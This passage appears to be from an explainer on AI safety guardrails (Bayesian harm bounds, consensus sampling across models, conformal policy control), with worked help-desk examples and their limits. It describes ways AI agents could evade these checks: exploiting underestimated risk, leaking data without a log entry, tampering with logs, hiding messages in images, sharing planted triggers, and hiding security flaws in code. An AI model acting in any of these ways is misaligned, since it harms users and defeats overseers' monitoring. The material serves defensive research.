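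High rewards are therefore dangerous. The best arm explodes half the time. Rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so an arm whose average is one point lower explodes 16% of the time, and one whose average is two points lower explodes 2.3% of the time.

Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes and compared four guardrails, each of which blocked any arm whose estimated harm probability exceeded a threshold C. Two used the bounds for independent and dependent observations, one used the posterior average, and the fourth, a "cheating" guardrail, used the true vector. The cheating guardrail and the posterior average prevented every death when C was small enough. At C = 0.1, even the cheating guardrail had a moderately high death rate. It allowed arms two points below the best, and choosing such an arm 25 times gives a 44% chance of death.

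The experiment favours the posterior average because it draws the hidden vector from the same uniform distribution that the agent uses as its prior, which makes the average correct across many episodes. A worst-case bound matters more when the prior gives the true theory too little weight, and this experiment doesn't test that case.

The worst-case bound can also be very restrictive. To keep the true vector in the set with 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. All 1,024 vectors are then in the set at the first step, so for each arm the guardrail uses the vector that gives that arm the highest probability of exploding. If the guardrail blocks every arm, the episode ends.

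### Harm that nobody records

Designers need a process that produces data about harm, but they don't have to write down a safety rule. Suppose one theory predicts when private data leaks and another predicts when the help desk's log records a leak. The two agree as long as the log works, so no evidence from that period favours the first theory. If the agent finds a way to leak data without a log entry, the second theory predicts no harm.

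Taking the maximum helps here because a small enough α probably keeps both theories in the set, and the guardrail then uses the higher prediction. After a failure, however, the false log entries count against the correct theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating log tampering as itself a harm, so that the guardrail can try to prevent the first instance.

The bound also requires the true theory to be among the candidates. In their example of what can go wrong otherwise, a coin is fair but the only candidate theories give it equal and opposite biases. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one theory and near-certainty in the other, and a harm estimate based on whichever theory is more probable at the time would swing with it.

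In practice, a neural network would have to estimate the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for its errors. An agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. The same problem arises with a learned base, except that here the errors are in a learned estimate of harm rather than a learned model of behaviour.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address part of this problem. They propose training a predictor to approximate the posterior over statements in natural language, without rewarding it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that answering would raise the probability of harm too much compared with abstaining. They argue that, to be dangerous, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many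 questions. They prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, under assumptions about how training works and how rare such predictors are.

This guarantee measures harm using the posterior rather than the true theory. A perfectly honest predictor can still miss a hazard if the data contain too little information to recognize it. The paper excludes these mistakes from its safety result, whereas the 2024 bound covers them as long as the true theory remains in the set.

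### Sampling where several models agree

Consensus sampling needs no theory of the world. The version described earlier compared an output's lowest probability across the models with its average. In the general version, designers have k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm does the following:

1. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model.
2. It computes the probability that each model gives this output, and divides the average of the s lowest by the average of all k.
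3. It returns the output with a probability equal to this ratio. Otherwise it tries again, and after R failed attempts it abstains.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average probability of one among the safest s models. The bound applies to every set of unsafe outputs, so it holds without a definition of "unsafe". On each attempt, the algorithm returns a given output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This average can't exceed the average over any s models, including the safest. Adding these probabilities over all unsafe outputs and allowing for R attempts gives the bound.

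Suppose a third model, *rogue*, joins the *lax* and *strict* help desk models, and the designers set s = 2.

| Action | Lax | Strict | Rogue | Average of two lowest | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tickets in order | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.433 |
| Reply with stock text | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.263 |
| Close every ticket unread | 0.01 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.303 |

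Using the output of a randomly chosen model would close tickets unread 30% of the time. With one attempt, consensus sampling closes them unread 0.5% of the time, which equals the average of the rates for *lax* and *strict*. It abstains half the time, because the average of the two lowest probabilities for each output, summed over all outputs, is 0.5. With five attempts, it abstains 3% of the time and closes tickets unread just under 1% of the time, compared with a bound of 2.5%.

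The chance of abstaining depends on how much the safe models overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R attempts is at most 0.9^R. It takes 44 attempts to bring this limit below 1%, and the bound then allows up to 44 times the average risk of the two safe models. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off between worst-case risk and abstention.

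### Hidden messages and shared flaws

The method's main advantage is that it can block harm that nobody can see. Kalai and colleagues tested it on images that secretly encode a fictitious credit card number. Two of their three sources drew ordinary images from the model Janus-Pro-7B, and the third hid a number in every image. Picking a source at random gives an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned such an image. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one attempt, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

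With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12%, at 95% confidence. The test was also easy because the two ordinary sources were the same model and so overlapped completely, whereas two independently trained models would overlap much less. With complete overlap, the theory predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The third source was also easy to catch because it gave its own image a probability of 1, which the ordinary model would hardly ever match.

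The theory also limits how much a hidden message can reveal. One response carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits chosen by the unsafe models, or about 2.3 bits for R = 4. At that rate, leaking the 67-bit card number would take about 29 responses.

The protection disappears if unsafe models agree. Suppose a copy of *rogue* replaces *lax*, while the designers still assume that two of the three models are safe. The average of the two lowest probabilities for closing tickets unread rises from 0.005 to 0.45, and 82% of the sampler's outputs close tickets unread. The theorem still holds, but the safest two models now include a *rogue*, so their average risk is 45%.

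If the designers set s = 1, the sampler would never close tickets unread, because *strict* never does. But it would abstain with 90% probability on each attempt, and in general a single hostile model can make it always abstain.

How likely unsafe models are to agree depends on why they are unsafe. With three models and s = 2, an attacker has to plant the same hidden trigger in at least two of them, so planting it in one achieves little. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, often work on many models at once. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to help more against planted triggers than against jailbreaks of current language models. Models that learned from the same web text may also share fitting errors, which the sampler can't distinguish from good behavior that the models share.

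### Choosing the cap from past outcomes

A quantilizer's designers must pick q without knowing how much harm the base distribution does. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) choose a similar cap from data. They assume a safe policy whose average loss is within the user's tolerance α, records of its outcomes, and a new policy optimized for reward. The method caps each action's probability under the new policy at β times its probability under the safe one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

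Let the safe policy be the original help desk base, which closes tickets unread 1% of the time. The optimized policy closes them unread 80% of the time, sends stock replies 10% of the time and takes each of the other two actions 5% of the time. With β = 5, the cap cuts the probability of closing tickets unread from 80% to 5% and leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The total is then 25%, so rescaling raises the probability of closing tickets unread to 20%, which gives a density ratio of 20 instead of 5. A designer who chose β by hand could easily miss this, but the calibration takes it into account.

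The calibration estimates the new policy's loss by weighting each old record by its density ratio, so a record of an action that the new policy takes five times as often counts five times. Choosing the least cautious policy whose estimated risk is acceptable would introduce a bias. If a hundred candidates all have a true risk of 5%, the lowest estimate will be below 5%.

Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the safe policy and raise β step by step, stopping before the estimate first exceeds α. They also add an imaginary record with the largest possible loss and weight to allow for the outcome not yet seen.

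Suppose closing a ticket unread has a loss of 1, every other action has a loss of 0, and the tolerance is 5%. If 10 of 1,000 records show a ticket closed unread, the method allows the new policy to close about 4.6% of tickets unread. If the designers have only 100 records and one shows a ticket closed unread, the limit is about 2.6%. The limit approaches 5% with more data.

The theorem limits the expected loss to

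α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The number ε measures how much the chosen β would change, in relative terms, if a different record replaced one of those used for calibration. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the limit is about 6%.

### Where the calibration works

This guarantee suits frequent, measurable failures better than rare disasters. Suppose none of 1,000 records shows harm. The imaginary record alone then makes the estimate about r/(1,000 + r), where r is the new policy's largest density ratio. A tolerance of 1% allows a ratio of about 10, but a tolerance of 0.1% allows only about 1, and at a ratio of 1 the new policy is the same as the safe policy. For a one-in-a-million tolerance and a ratio of 10, the designers would need about ten million harmless records. They would also need an ε well below one in a million, or the second term in the theorem would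 exceed the tolerance.

Experiments on policy control use much looser tolerances. In three data-selection tasks, the method kept the rate of constraint violations at the target of 20%, and in some cases the resulting models predicted better than those trained without the limit. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for a task modelled on protein design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Limiting the infeasible share to levels above 60% slightly improved the search, probably because it wasted fewer trials.

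Several assumptions restrict the guarantee further:

- People have to be able to measure the loss on past data, and it must have a known maximum.
- The situations the agent meets must keep coming from the same distribution as before.
- The loss stays within the limit on average, so the agent can still be dangerous for one particular kind of customer.
- The theorem uses exact weights, which are too expensive to compute. The published method approximates them and takes the largest weight from a sample, which can miss a rare action with an enormous density ratio.

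The method also needs the probabilities that the policy behind the records assigned to its actions. If that policy is a trained model, designers can compute them, and the model's fitting errors don't weaken the guarantee because the model itself produced the records. If the records come from people, someone has to estimate how likely each action was. Prinster and colleagues mention density estimation for such cases, but its fitting errors would affect the guarantee.

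### What replaces the trusted distribution

| | Bayesian guardrail | Consensus sampling | Conformal policy control |
|---|---|---|---|
| In place of a trusted distribution | A true theory among the candidates | At least s safe models out of k | A policy with measured, acceptable losses |
| Harm it covers | An event that every theory can predict | Any set of outputs | A bounded loss that people can measure |
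| What defeats it | The true theory is missing or α is too high | Too many models share a flaw | The records miss the harm, or circumstances change |

Of these assumptions, designers can best check the one about measured losses, because they can look at the records. They can't confirm that a list of theories contains the true one. If the harm is undetectable, they also can't inspect outputs to confirm that two of three models are safe.

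But measurement doesn't help with harm that people fail to notice. If a model hides a security flaw in its code, the records show a loss of zero and the calibration allows more code like it. Consensus sampling can block that code if the other models would almost never write it. If all the models learned the same outdated refund rule, the sampler will pass it on, but customer complaints would soon show up in the records.
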